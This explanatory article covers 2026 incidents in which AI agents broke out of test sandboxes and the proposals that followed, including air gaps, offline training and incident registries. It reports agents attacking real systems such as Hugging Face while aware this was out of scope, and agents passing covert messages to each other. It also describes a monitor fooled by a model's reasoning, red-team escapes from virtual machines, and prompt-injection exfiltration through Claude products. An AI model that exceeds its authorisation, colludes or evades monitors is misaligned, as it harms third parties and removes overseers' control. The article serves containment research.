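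These cases therefore don't show how well a sealed environment holds, but they do show that people can wrongly believe for months that an environment is sealed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest case known at the time had gone undetected for about three months. The January case took even longer to discover.

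An air gap would prevent this kind of mistake, but is harder to arrange for an outside tester, because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls and the tester's environment has to exchange messages with it. For a true air gap, the tester would have to work inside Anthropic's facility, or Anthropic would have to hand over a copy of the model, which would give thieves another place to steal it from. Anthropic now asks testers to allow a connection to the model and nothing else, and to check this before every evaluation. This is still a software rule that blocks everything with one exception, the same general arrangement that failed at OpenAI. However, a link that carries only messages to and from a model should offer fewer ways out than a server that fetches files from the internet.

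### Engineering failure or knowing misconduct

People disagree about whether these incidents were engineering failures or a sign that models knowingly cross limits. Those who blame the engineering say that companies gave hacking agents impossible or badly described tasks, removed their safeguards and left a way out, so the agents did roughly what the set-up encouraged. Others say that a well-behaved agent would have stayed within the limits of its task even with a way out, and that these agents could tell what those limits were.

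In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks). It argued that the models had treated real systems as part of an exercise because they had been told they were in one. Anthropic withdrew this judgment in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Further work had persuaded it that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

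Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for OpenAI's agents. The instructions allowed only one way of getting each flag, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

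A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering. The veto came during a mass break-in, which suggests that the agents could apply limits but did so selectively.

Evidence also supports the engineering view. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it supplies with its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. If this finding holds, the difference between a dangerous agent and a fairly safe one may lie largely in how developers set it up. However, OpenAI designed these tests after the incident, and even with a reduction of that size, some attacks would remain when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

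### Evidence that could separate the two readings

If a model does harm only because it thinks its surroundings are fake, it should stop when it learns that they are real. Researchers can test this by restarting the model from a point in the original transcript, changing the evidence about whether its surroundings are real, and measuring how often it still takes the harmful action. If the model was honestly mistaken, that rate should be close to zero when the evidence indicates that its surroundings are real. If it doesn't care whether they are real, the rate should be close to what it is when the model has reason to believe it is in a simulation.

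Anthropic ran this experiment on three of its four incidents, and the models came out differently:

- **Mythos 5** behaved much the same when the evidence of a real internet became stronger, even though it acknowledged more often that it might do real harm. It stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt.
- **Opus 4.7** already knew that its target was real, so the researchers changed the evidence about permission instead. It attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
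- **The internal research model** had stopped of its own accord in the original run, but in most of the repeats it continued. Its good behaviour may have been luck.

The results are fairly consistent with an honest mistake by Opus 4.7, though it was careless not to check whether it had permission, but they don't fit that explanation well for Mythos 5. Anthropic also showed the evidence from the incident, piece by piece, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no task to finish. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the copy trying to win the exercise. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about pursuing the goal made it less likely to do so.

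No one has published a comparable experiment on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. A useful test would give that model three kinds of task in a simulated copy of the sandbox: solvable ones, impossible ones, and impossible ones with a permitted way to give up. If faulty tasks are the main cause of break-outs, as the engineering view holds, break-outs should be rare in the first and third groups. Researchers could also remove the message board to find out how many agents would have attacked without hundreds of others doing the same.

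Even then, both readings may be correct. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind its internal model, the model became increasingly inclined to probe its surroundings, and that training had rewarded it when the probing worked. Some of the agents of 8 July had also trained in the weeks when the package server was leaking. On this account, an engineering fault in training produced a model that later crossed limits knowingly. Anthropic tested the idea by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that it could win by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much.

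Training a model in a leaky sandbox can therefore do lasting damage, because it may reward the model for finding leaks. OpenAI patched the server in July, but the model it then began using again had already learnt to look for ways around such repairs.

The answer also affects what a container's builders can rely on. If the incidents were mostly engineering failures, well-made tasks, clear instructions and a correctly sealed sandbox should leave few attempts for the barrier to stop. If models cross limits knowingly, the attempts will continue, and monitors will have to judge a model's actions without trusting its own account of them. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness, on the old transcripts. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was a simulation.

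## The October 2026 call to air-gap cyber-capable models

On 13 October 2026, 420 scientists called on AI developers to keep cyber-capable models disconnected from the internet for the time being. The summer's break-outs prompted their letter, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories write that people can see the incidents as evidence that alignment matters or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and that developers need both better alignment and stronger sandboxes. Without immediate changes, they expect such incidents to continue and to do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

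David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said its drafters had first talked with people in both the AI and security communities (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories come from both communities and include the cryptographer Dan Boneh of Stanford, the machine-learning researcher Yarin Gal of Oxford, and Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance. Nearly 70 signatories, about one in six, are Canadian. The signatories come from 34 countries, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

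Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. This disagreement is more about what the incidents mean than about the remedy, since anyone who blames bad engineering has good reason to want a better barrier.

### What the signatories ask for

The letter makes three recommendations:

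1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and "initially default to airgapping" those models.
2. Governments and experts should help set up an international body. It would standardise the best methods of alignment, and of containment that allows a model more access than an air gap does, such as an internet connection. It would also keep a record of containment failures.
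3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The letter uses some terms loosely. It explains airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet", so a developer might claim to comply by using a firewall, though that would be hard to call "high-assurance" after what happened at OpenAI.

The letter also doesn't define a cyber-capable model, and the threshold matters. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, yet it was one of the two models whose agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule covering only models able to complete Zero Energy would have exempted it.

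Press reports made the demands sound firmer than they are. Reuters reported that the researchers wanted independent oversight and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, but the letter contains neither phrase. It proposes a body with a mandate to record failures, but does not mention any power to inspect or punish laboratories. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, wrote that the scientists wanted AI systems air-gapped until they are "proven safe". The letter does not set that condition, which would be very hard to meet for a system as complicated as a language model.

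### An air gap as a first step

The signatories recommend air-gapping only "in the short term", and they expect many models to be online. For those models, they want developers to balance what a model is allowed to do against how well anyone can predict that its actions won't cause a security failure. They write that this ability to predict is currently limited.

This balance could be hard to achieve. If a company's agents take 10 million actions a day on the internet, and one action in a billion causes a serious security failure, the company should expect a failure about every 100 days. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, it would have to observe about three billion actions without a failure, which would take 300 days. By then it would probably have a newer model. A company can reduce the risk more quickly by limiting what its agents can do, for example by letting them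 read web pages but not log in anywhere.

The signatories therefore accept the weak claim that isolation alone is not enough, but reject the strong claim that it gives little safety. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-out at OpenAI's offices also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan had already looked for a middle ground between the security and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

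It is less clear how long the short term would last. The Center for AI Safety expects that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will take years, and that AI abilities will advance much faster. If so, developers who wait for trustworthy software barriers may have to keep several generations of models behind an air gap. That would be expensive, and they might stop waiting before the barriers are ready.

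### The White House accord and developers who stay out

A month before the letter, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Landymore calls it President Trump's "Accord on Super Intelligence" and names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the signatories. The companies committed to voluntary safety measures, and Reuters reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

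The letter applies to more organisations than the accord. It covers anyone who tests a cyber-capable model, which would include outside testers such as Irregular, the firm that built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. It also calls for compulsory reporting. But people who run AI companies signed the accord, whereas the scientists can only ask developers to comply. The letter binds nobody until governments act on it, and a developer that ignores it may move faster than competitors that comply.

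Isolation by only some developers still helps, because each one reduces the danger from its own models whatever the others do. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and that an air gap cuts that chance to 1%.

| Developers that use an air gap | Chance of at least one serious incident in a year |
|---|---:|
| None of 10 | 65% |
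| 6 of 10 | 38% |
| 9 of 10 | 18% |
| All 10 | 10% |

Voluntary action by six developers removes a good part of the risk. But a single holdout leaves nearly twice as much risk as there would be if every developer complied. This is a strong argument for a rule that covers everyone. The holdout's real effect could be larger, because the developers least willing to isolate their models may also be the most careless in other ways.

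Governments disagree about whether they need a new body. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters four days before the letter came out that the EU's AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act is binding law, so it avoids the accord's main weakness, but it can't directly govern a test outside the EU of a model that nobody offers in Europe. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board". As Riehl describes it, the board would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and include a way to report incidents, which would give it more authority than the body proposed in the letter.

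### What an incident registry would catch

A case from Australia shows why the signatories want compulsory reports. OpenAI had given an agent an internal test that involved finding out how much Australia spends on medicines. On 18 June the agent broke into a government statistics service and gained high-level access that let it write files to the server. Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI says it discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days later. The Australian government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

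A duty to report would not have shortened those 54 days, because a developer can't report something it has not noticed. A registry could help if victims used it too. Someone who found a strange intrusion could enter the date and the type of system, and developers could search their logs for a match. After Hugging Face announced its intrusion in July, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. A shared record might have led OpenAI to search sooner. A registry would have helped less with the organisations that Anthropic's models hacked, since the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. A registry therefore depends on monitoring by developers or victims.

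The letter asks the body to record containment failures. Researchers comparing barriers would also need to know how often each one held. Ten failures of software sandboxes and one of an air gap would not show that air gaps work better if developers had run a thousand times as many tests in sandboxes. Anthropic gave both figures for its first search, three incidents in 141,006 runs, and a registry could require the same from every developer.

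Publication also carries a risk, because a detailed report could teach attackers, or future models that train on it, how a barrier failed. The letter says only that incidents should "eventually" become public, which leaves time for repairs but not for every developer with a similar system to learn of the problem and fix it. The body could warn developers privately first and publish a less technical account later.

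### Security practitioners who wanted air gaps in July

Some security professionals had called for air gaps more than two months before the scientists did. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, concluded from the OpenAI break-out that ordinary sandboxes were no longer enough. "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump," he told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation such as an air gap, and that the industry should discuss whether to slow down. Alspach describes a physical air gap, which is stricter than the letter's wording.

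Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology, a technology services company, said the industry needs a safe place to test such models and that his company's test centre provides one. Customers can try AI hacking tools there without exposing their live systems. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and Accenture and Todyl also sell security services. However, recommending an air gap is not especially lucrative, since it mostly means going without network connections.

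These practitioners based their argument on the failure of one software barrier, but that failure does not show how well an air gap would work in its place.

### Less realistic tests

Researchers quoted in the French article *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet* object that a strict air gap makes tests less realistic. Human attackers look up documentation, download tools and search for information about their target. A model that can't do these things during a test may look less dangerous than it is, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards.

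In the July test in which agents acted online without permission, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them. It put the agents in virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems, but deliberately gave them open internet access because, it said, a capable human attacker would have it.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluations could resume, following three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of test design. "Tighter controls" suggests that some tests will keep some form of connection. AISI evidently thought it could still learn what it needed from somewhat less realistic tests.

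An air gap limits what a test can show mainly when the model fails. A model that succeeds without the internet could presumably succeed with it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over Zero Energy with no internet access, and a connection could hardly have made that finding more alarming. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with one web search. Developers can therefore start every test offline and consider more access only for models that fail. They could first give those models an offline copy of the web, which restores much of the missing information without a live connection.

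An air gap makes tests of a model's behavior less informative, more so than tests of its capabilities. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it had convinced itself that the internet was a simulation, and behind an air gap that belief would be correct. A model that attacks a fake company in an offline test might leave a real one alone, and a model that behaves well might do so because it suspects it is being watched. Offline tests can't fully settle how either model would behave on the real internet. A live test could, but only by putting real people at risk without their consent, which is hard to justify as a routine.

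The agent in the Australian case was looking for public spending figures, so a rule that isolated models only during hacking tests would have missed it. The letter avoids this gap by applying its default to models rather than to types of test. But the figures were on the internet, and an air-gapped agent could have found them only if somebody had copied the right pages in advance. A broad rule is safer, but it interferes with much more ordinary work.

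### Models already in public use

Some of today's leading models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are very good at hacking, and customers use them over the internet. The letter's first recommendation covers organisations that deploy models as well as those that test them. Read literally, it would require OpenAI to take Astra offline or supply it only to customers who run it on isolated networks. The signatories probably don't intend this for every such model, since they also ask for standards that would let models connect safely. However, they do not explain when a model should move from isolation to connection under those standards.

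*Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives, proposes that companies make their best models widely available for defensive work, such as finding flaws and reviewing code, but put tighter controls on features that allow large-scale attacks, such as unsupervised internet connections and access to login credentials. The piece points out that Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with a Chinese open-weight model because leading American models refused to help.

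This proposal is more compatible with the letter than it may seem. A model behind an air gap can still review code that someone brings to it. An air gap would hinder defenders who need a model to watch a live network and respond within seconds. Those defenders need a connection, but the operator can restrict it to the network they are defending.

Neither approach works for a model whose files anyone can download. Schneier's example in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* is Kimi K3, a free and open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that rivals American ones. Nobody can force its users to keep restrictions on it or run it offline. Schneier adds that smaller models can match leading ones if they have a more sophisticated harness, and that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's vulnerability-finding results this way. He concludes that many models could have done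 what OpenAI's did.

That may be too sweeping. Finding flaws in code is only part of a long attack, and on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes while its successor had eleven out of eleven. New models can evidently do things that their predecessors can't. An air gap around unreleased models protects the public from accidents with those new abilities while even the developer doesn't know what they are, though it can't stop criminals from misusing an older model that is already on their computers.

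Potential victims can also disconnect themselves. In *The Galactica option* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan has in mind disconnecting refrigerators and electricity substations. His estimate that an air gap makes any system about a thousand times more secure is a guess. Isolating a substation has an advantage over isolating a model, because it protects against every attacker, including a model whose developer has never heard of the letter. Disconnecting can't protect a company like Hugging Face, whose business requires being online.

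Connected agents can also influence one another even when each has its own sandbox. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents left each other instructions in shared storage, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did (quoted in Willison, 2026). He warns that personal agents connected by email and shared documents would supply the ingredients of a worm, a harmful program that spreads from one machine to the next. Standards for connected models would therefore have to cover what agents can pass to each other as well as what each can do alone.

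### What people carry across the gap

An air-gapped laboratory still has to bring in software and take out results. NetFoundry's *The Air Gap Is a Myth* argues that supposedly isolated networks in industry and defence have always had USB drives, maintenance laptops and remote sessions by suppliers. NetFoundry sells network security products, so it has an interest in calling air gaps a myth. A network that accepts remote sessions is also not air-gapped. But NetFoundry's point about drives and laptops is sound, because staff under pressure will find the quickest way to move a file.

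Stuxnet is the best-known example of malware reaching an isolated site. It was discovered in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, where the control computers had no internet connection. Sloan's post places the centrifuges at Fordo, another Iranian site. Sloan says somebody carried the malware in on a USB stick. Most experts attribute the operation to the United States and Israel.

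Stuxnet proves that an air gap cannot keep out harmful software if people bring it in, even at a heavily guarded site whose owners know they have powerful enemies. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI could, in Sourbut's terms, break out rather than break in. The attackers were outside, with intelligence services, plenty of money and years to study the plant's equipment and arrange for a carrier. An AI that starts inside has none of these advantages unless it can win the help of someone who visits it.

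The goals differ too. Stuxnet could do its damage without further contact with its senders. A model might likewise do harm by getting a small program onto an outgoing drive, but the model itself would still be behind the air gap, unable to see what had happened or correct a mistake. To escape fully, it would also need somebody to carry its weights out and run them on suitable hardware.

In other respects, the AI is better placed than the state behind Stuxnet. People at Natanz did not want to bring Stuxnet in, but an AI laboratory wants its model's output and takes some of it out every day, in files the model may have written. However, the laboratory knows which machine to distrust and can design its file transfers accordingly. It can allow only small files in simple formats, have someone without access to the model inspect them, and never bring an outgoing drive back in. Sourbut observes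 that people often remain the most vulnerable part of a secure system, so these rules must be enforced, including by searches at the door.

Suppose staff carry out 20 files a week for 50 weeks, and each file has a one in 10,000 chance of taking something harmful past the inspectors. The chance that at least one does so during the year is about 10%. That is a substantial risk for a model that could cause a catastrophe, but the laboratory can lower it by letting fewer files leave or by inspecting them more closely. The laboratory also knows about all thousand authorised crossings in advance, whereas the hundreds of agents that used OpenAI's package server could try thousands of requests before anybody looked at the logs.

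## Training offline at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had another break-out on 20 September 2026, before the scientists published their letter on 13 October. One of its research models in training slipped through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Nobody had asked the model to test those restrictions. According to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), the model was doing an ordinary search exercise, finding out about a person from clues in a blog, and went outside after its search ran into trouble.

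OpenAI had strengthened its controls only a month earlier. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet, then allowed the jobs to resume one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the models the company meant to release. It also sets out new rules, including that a single compromised job or supporting service should not be enough to give an agent internet access.

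OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the runs it thought riskiest. From August, it monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something suspicious. If staff could not confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were supposed to pause the activity. On 19 July, staff had begun stopping the runs five and a half hours after an alarm.

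A single gap was still enough to allow the September incident. OpenAI had only started to implement the new rules by August, so the gap may have been somewhere they did not yet apply. Like the Australian break-in, the incident began with a harmless request for information.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the incident forced OpenAI to suspend its primary training. Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. Counting the earlier pause, the company had halted important training for about 25 days between late July and the start of October. That is a real setback for a company in a close race, and it is some evidence against the view that developers will never slow down for containment.

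### A stored web in place of the live one

On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its most advanced models would train without the live internet. They now practise searching and browsing on a large offline copy of the web. An agent's sandbox can reach only these offline resources, not the live internet, other agents' sandboxes or OpenAI's own infrastructure. In July, by contrast, every agent could write to the same package server, and agents used it to exchange messages.

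OpenAI uses several layers of defence to keep agents from going online, including a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine, monitoring, and limits on network and cloud access. It designed the boundary to hold even when an agent is actively looking for a way round it. This is the defence in depth that Babcock and colleagues had recommended.

OpenAI presents the restriction as temporary. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company's reasons are the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. Kitson says the restriction will stay until OpenAI has developed stronger security measures.

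Those two statements do not quite match. If alignment is part of the reason for going offline, a better sandbox alone should not be enough to restore internet access. Outsiders also could not check whether the "stronger" threshold had been met, so in practice OpenAI will decide when it has met its own condition, perhaps while a competitor is ahead.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, suggests a firmer way of deciding. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.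 Publishing a safety case for restoring live access would at least let outsiders see which evidence the company was relying on.

### What the red team found

OpenAI then had its own models attack the new boundary, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, a model for security work, and an unreleased research model. Even 200 billion tokens would be enough for about 2,700 runs of the length that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

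OpenAI gave the agents three kinds of goal, and they had some success with all of them.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Get out of a hardened virtual machine | Agents combined several flaws and ran code on the underlying computer |
| Reach the live internet | Agents found limited access through nearly all the supporting services that need an outside connection |
| Contact an agent working on a separate task | Agents passed messages by way of resources that the tasks shared, in most cases slowly |

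The conditions favoured the attackers. OpenAI gave them the source code, settings and documentation of its infrastructure, which an ordinary agent in training would not have. Some tests also assumed that the agent had already got past the inner defences, to find out whether the outer ones would hold. A success in such a test shows a weakness in one layer, not a complete route from the sandbox to the internet.

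The tests of messages between agents need similar care. As 机器之心 explains, most of them told the agents which channel to try or how to encode a message. In another, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves. All the agents were following instructions, so the results are evidence that they can communicate this way, but little evidence of whether they would start unprompted. Agents had already done so in July, when they built their message boards without being asked.

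These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described, in a far larger system than he had in mind. Even a slow channel can carry a hint about how to cheat on a task, and agents sought roughly that kind of help from one another in the spring.

In August, Dinaburg's agent had failed to escape a stripped-down virtual machine. OpenAI's red team escaped lightweight machines of the same general kind, but it had newer models, inside information and much more computing power. A barrier that withstands a few days of testing by one researcher may therefore fail against an attacker with more resources, and a developer training a frontier model has to plan for that attacker.

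OpenAI fixed what it could and sent security patches to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and some widely used sandboxing tools. Other developers who install the patches also benefit. This is unusual for a safety measure, because most containment protects people only from the AI of the company that pays for it.

Kitson reports that OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches all attempts to get round its security. The company can be confident of this for the red team's attempts, because it knows when they happened. It can't count attempts by other agents that neither the monitors nor any person detected. OpenAI accepts that more powerful models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet.

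### Why this is not an air gap

Some reports have overstated how strict the new arrangement is. The headline in 机器之心 describes training as completely cut off from the network, and the news digest seldon.report's *23 October 2026* (2026) announced that OpenAI "air-gaps frontier training". The digest also confused the red-team exercise with the real break-ins, reporting test messages between OpenAI's own machines as stolen data.

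OpenAI says full physical isolation is not currently feasible because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. It therefore keeps the models in a software sandbox with an offline copy of the web, which combines the two lightest degrees of isolation. This sandbox is much better than the one that failed in July, but a working route to the internet still exists.

The red team found that nearly all the services that still had a connection, such as those for collecting logs and checking identities, offered some limited way onto the internet. An air gap would have left no such connections to attack.

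"Not feasible" here probably means not feasible for OpenAI's current system. A company could in principle keep its logs, alarms and login services inside an isolated building and staff them there. But it would have to replace services it now gets from outside, and engineers could no longer watch a run from their desks. Babcock had predicted in a slide presentation that developers would keep their experiments on networked computers for similar reasons.

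Monitoring also conflicts with isolation more generally. OpenAI keeps connections open partly so that it can see what its models are doing, and those connections are weak points. Anthropic ran into the opposite problem with a product that works inside a virtual machine on the customer's computer. The virtual machine contained the AI, but it also stopped the customer's security software from monitoring what happened inside.

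OpenAI's policy came ten days after the scientists' letter, which loosely explains airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet". The policy fits that explanation only if "disconnecting" refers to what the model may use, rather than how its computers are wired. The timing is weak evidence that the letter persuaded OpenAI, because the incident and the pause had both come first.

### Anthropic ends live access in its evaluations

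Anthropic had taken a similar step two weeks earlier. While its evaluations were paused after the July discoveries, it had built a classifier to watch tests as they ran. If a model aggressively probes its surroundings, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The company then found a milder kind of trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases into four categories:

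- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It got round the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less serious than the hacking it had reported in July and September. Outsiders have little information to check that judgment, because Anthropic left out the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

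*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The four categories help explain why a detector might not have been enough. A model that fills in the wrong form is using a connection it is supposed to have, so a monitor designed to detect escapes may classify this as normal work. Removing the connection prevents the harm without anyone having to recognise it.

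Anthropic's decision is narrower than OpenAI's, which covers training. It also doesn't address the October cases that arose while staff were using Claude for their work. An employee who asks Claude to look something up on a government website needs the real website, so running evaluations offline doesn't protect the agency that runs it.

### What a model misses by practising offline

OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that find information, operate websites and use other people's software. If either company dropped these tasks from training, its models would be poorly prepared for the work customers want. With an offline copy of the web, a model can still learn to search, compare sources and notice when two pages disagree. Buying a train ticket is harder to practise, because a saved page does not respond unless somebody builds an imitation of the shop behind it. Imitations will also tend to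 be tidier than real websites, where forms break and prices change between visits.

Gaps in the copy may cause a worse problem than lost skill, because they give models a good reason to try to get out of the offline environment. Suppose each task requires ten particular pages, and the copy holds 95% of the pages that such tasks need. If the omissions are independent, all ten pages will be there only about 60% of the time, so about four tasks in ten will be impossible to complete as intended. With 99% coverage, about one task in ten will still be impossible. Missing material prompted OpenAI's agents to look for a way out in May and again in September. A developer that moves old web tasks into an offline copy therefore has to remove the ones the copy cannot support, or allow the model to say that it can't find the answer.

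Using a stored copy of the web also has advantages. The copy can stay the same for every run, while the live web changes every day, so it is easier for developers to repeat a test exactly. They can also leave out pages that contain the answers. If a model makes a mistake on a copied website, nobody outside the company has to fix the damage.

A model's beliefs about its surroundings are harder to deal with. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its internet was a simulation. A model that has only ever browsed a stored copy of the web would be right to conclude this, and when it first meets the real web, it may still act as though its actions there have no consequences. This is only a guess about how the training will generalise, but the developer can't test it offline, and customers may already be using the model when the first real test happens.

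OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Many research jobs also had to wait while engineers moved them to the new environments. The company gave priority to safety and alignment work to try to avoid delaying research that might eventually make isolation less necessary.

### Released models and the people who connect them

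Training a model offline isolates it only until training ends. Customers then give the finished model access to their files, passwords and internet connections, because that access makes it useful to them.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access had since become routine. Anthropic explains that as agents do more valuable work, holding them back means giving up more, so the calculation "tips heavily toward adoption" as long as products can be made safe. This illustrates the pressure to connect that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, though Anthropic concludes that it should limit how much damage a connected agent can do.

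It uses a different form of isolation for each of its main products.

| Product | Where Claude runs code | What it can reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Very little beyond the container |
| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's computer, with no network access unless the user approves it | The user's working folder, with wider permission to read |
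| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user has shared |

Claude Code originally asked for permission before almost every risky step, and users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, which could explain the high approval rate, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. The sandbox reduced requests by 84%. An automatic reviewer that can take over the approvals stops about 83% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task.

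In the most instructive failures, Claude leaked data without breaking out of its isolation. In an internal exercise in February, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. An outsider reported another case, in which hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork to send a user's documents to a stranger's account through a connection the product needs to function. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. It concluded that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there. This also applies to the connections OpenAI has kept for its training systems.

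In both cases a person was using Claude as a tool, so neither shows what a model with bad aims of its own would do. They do show that once a model is connected, its container has to check what passes through permitted connections as well as block all others. Anthropic had confidence in the blocking, reporting that standard, long-tested components had held and that its own additions had failed. OpenAI's red team has since sent patches to tools including gVisor, which Anthropic uses for claude.ai, and this gives some reason for caution. A patch does not prove that anyone could have escaped from Anthropic's version, but a component's good record against human attackers may not last against the newest models.

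OpenAI's latest public account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), treats isolation as a measure mainly for the early part of a model's life. It assigns sandboxes to the research stage. When staff begin using a model inside the company, the emphasis moves to testing its alignment and closely monitoring its behaviour, and when the public begins using it, to safeguards against large-scale misuse and misalignment. This order makes some sense because, as OpenAI points out, a model in development may not have finished its safety training, and researchers deliberately test it in ways that customers would not. But two of the company's three reasons for taking training offline were that alignment research and monitoring are not yet good enough, and those are the protections it has to rely on most after release.
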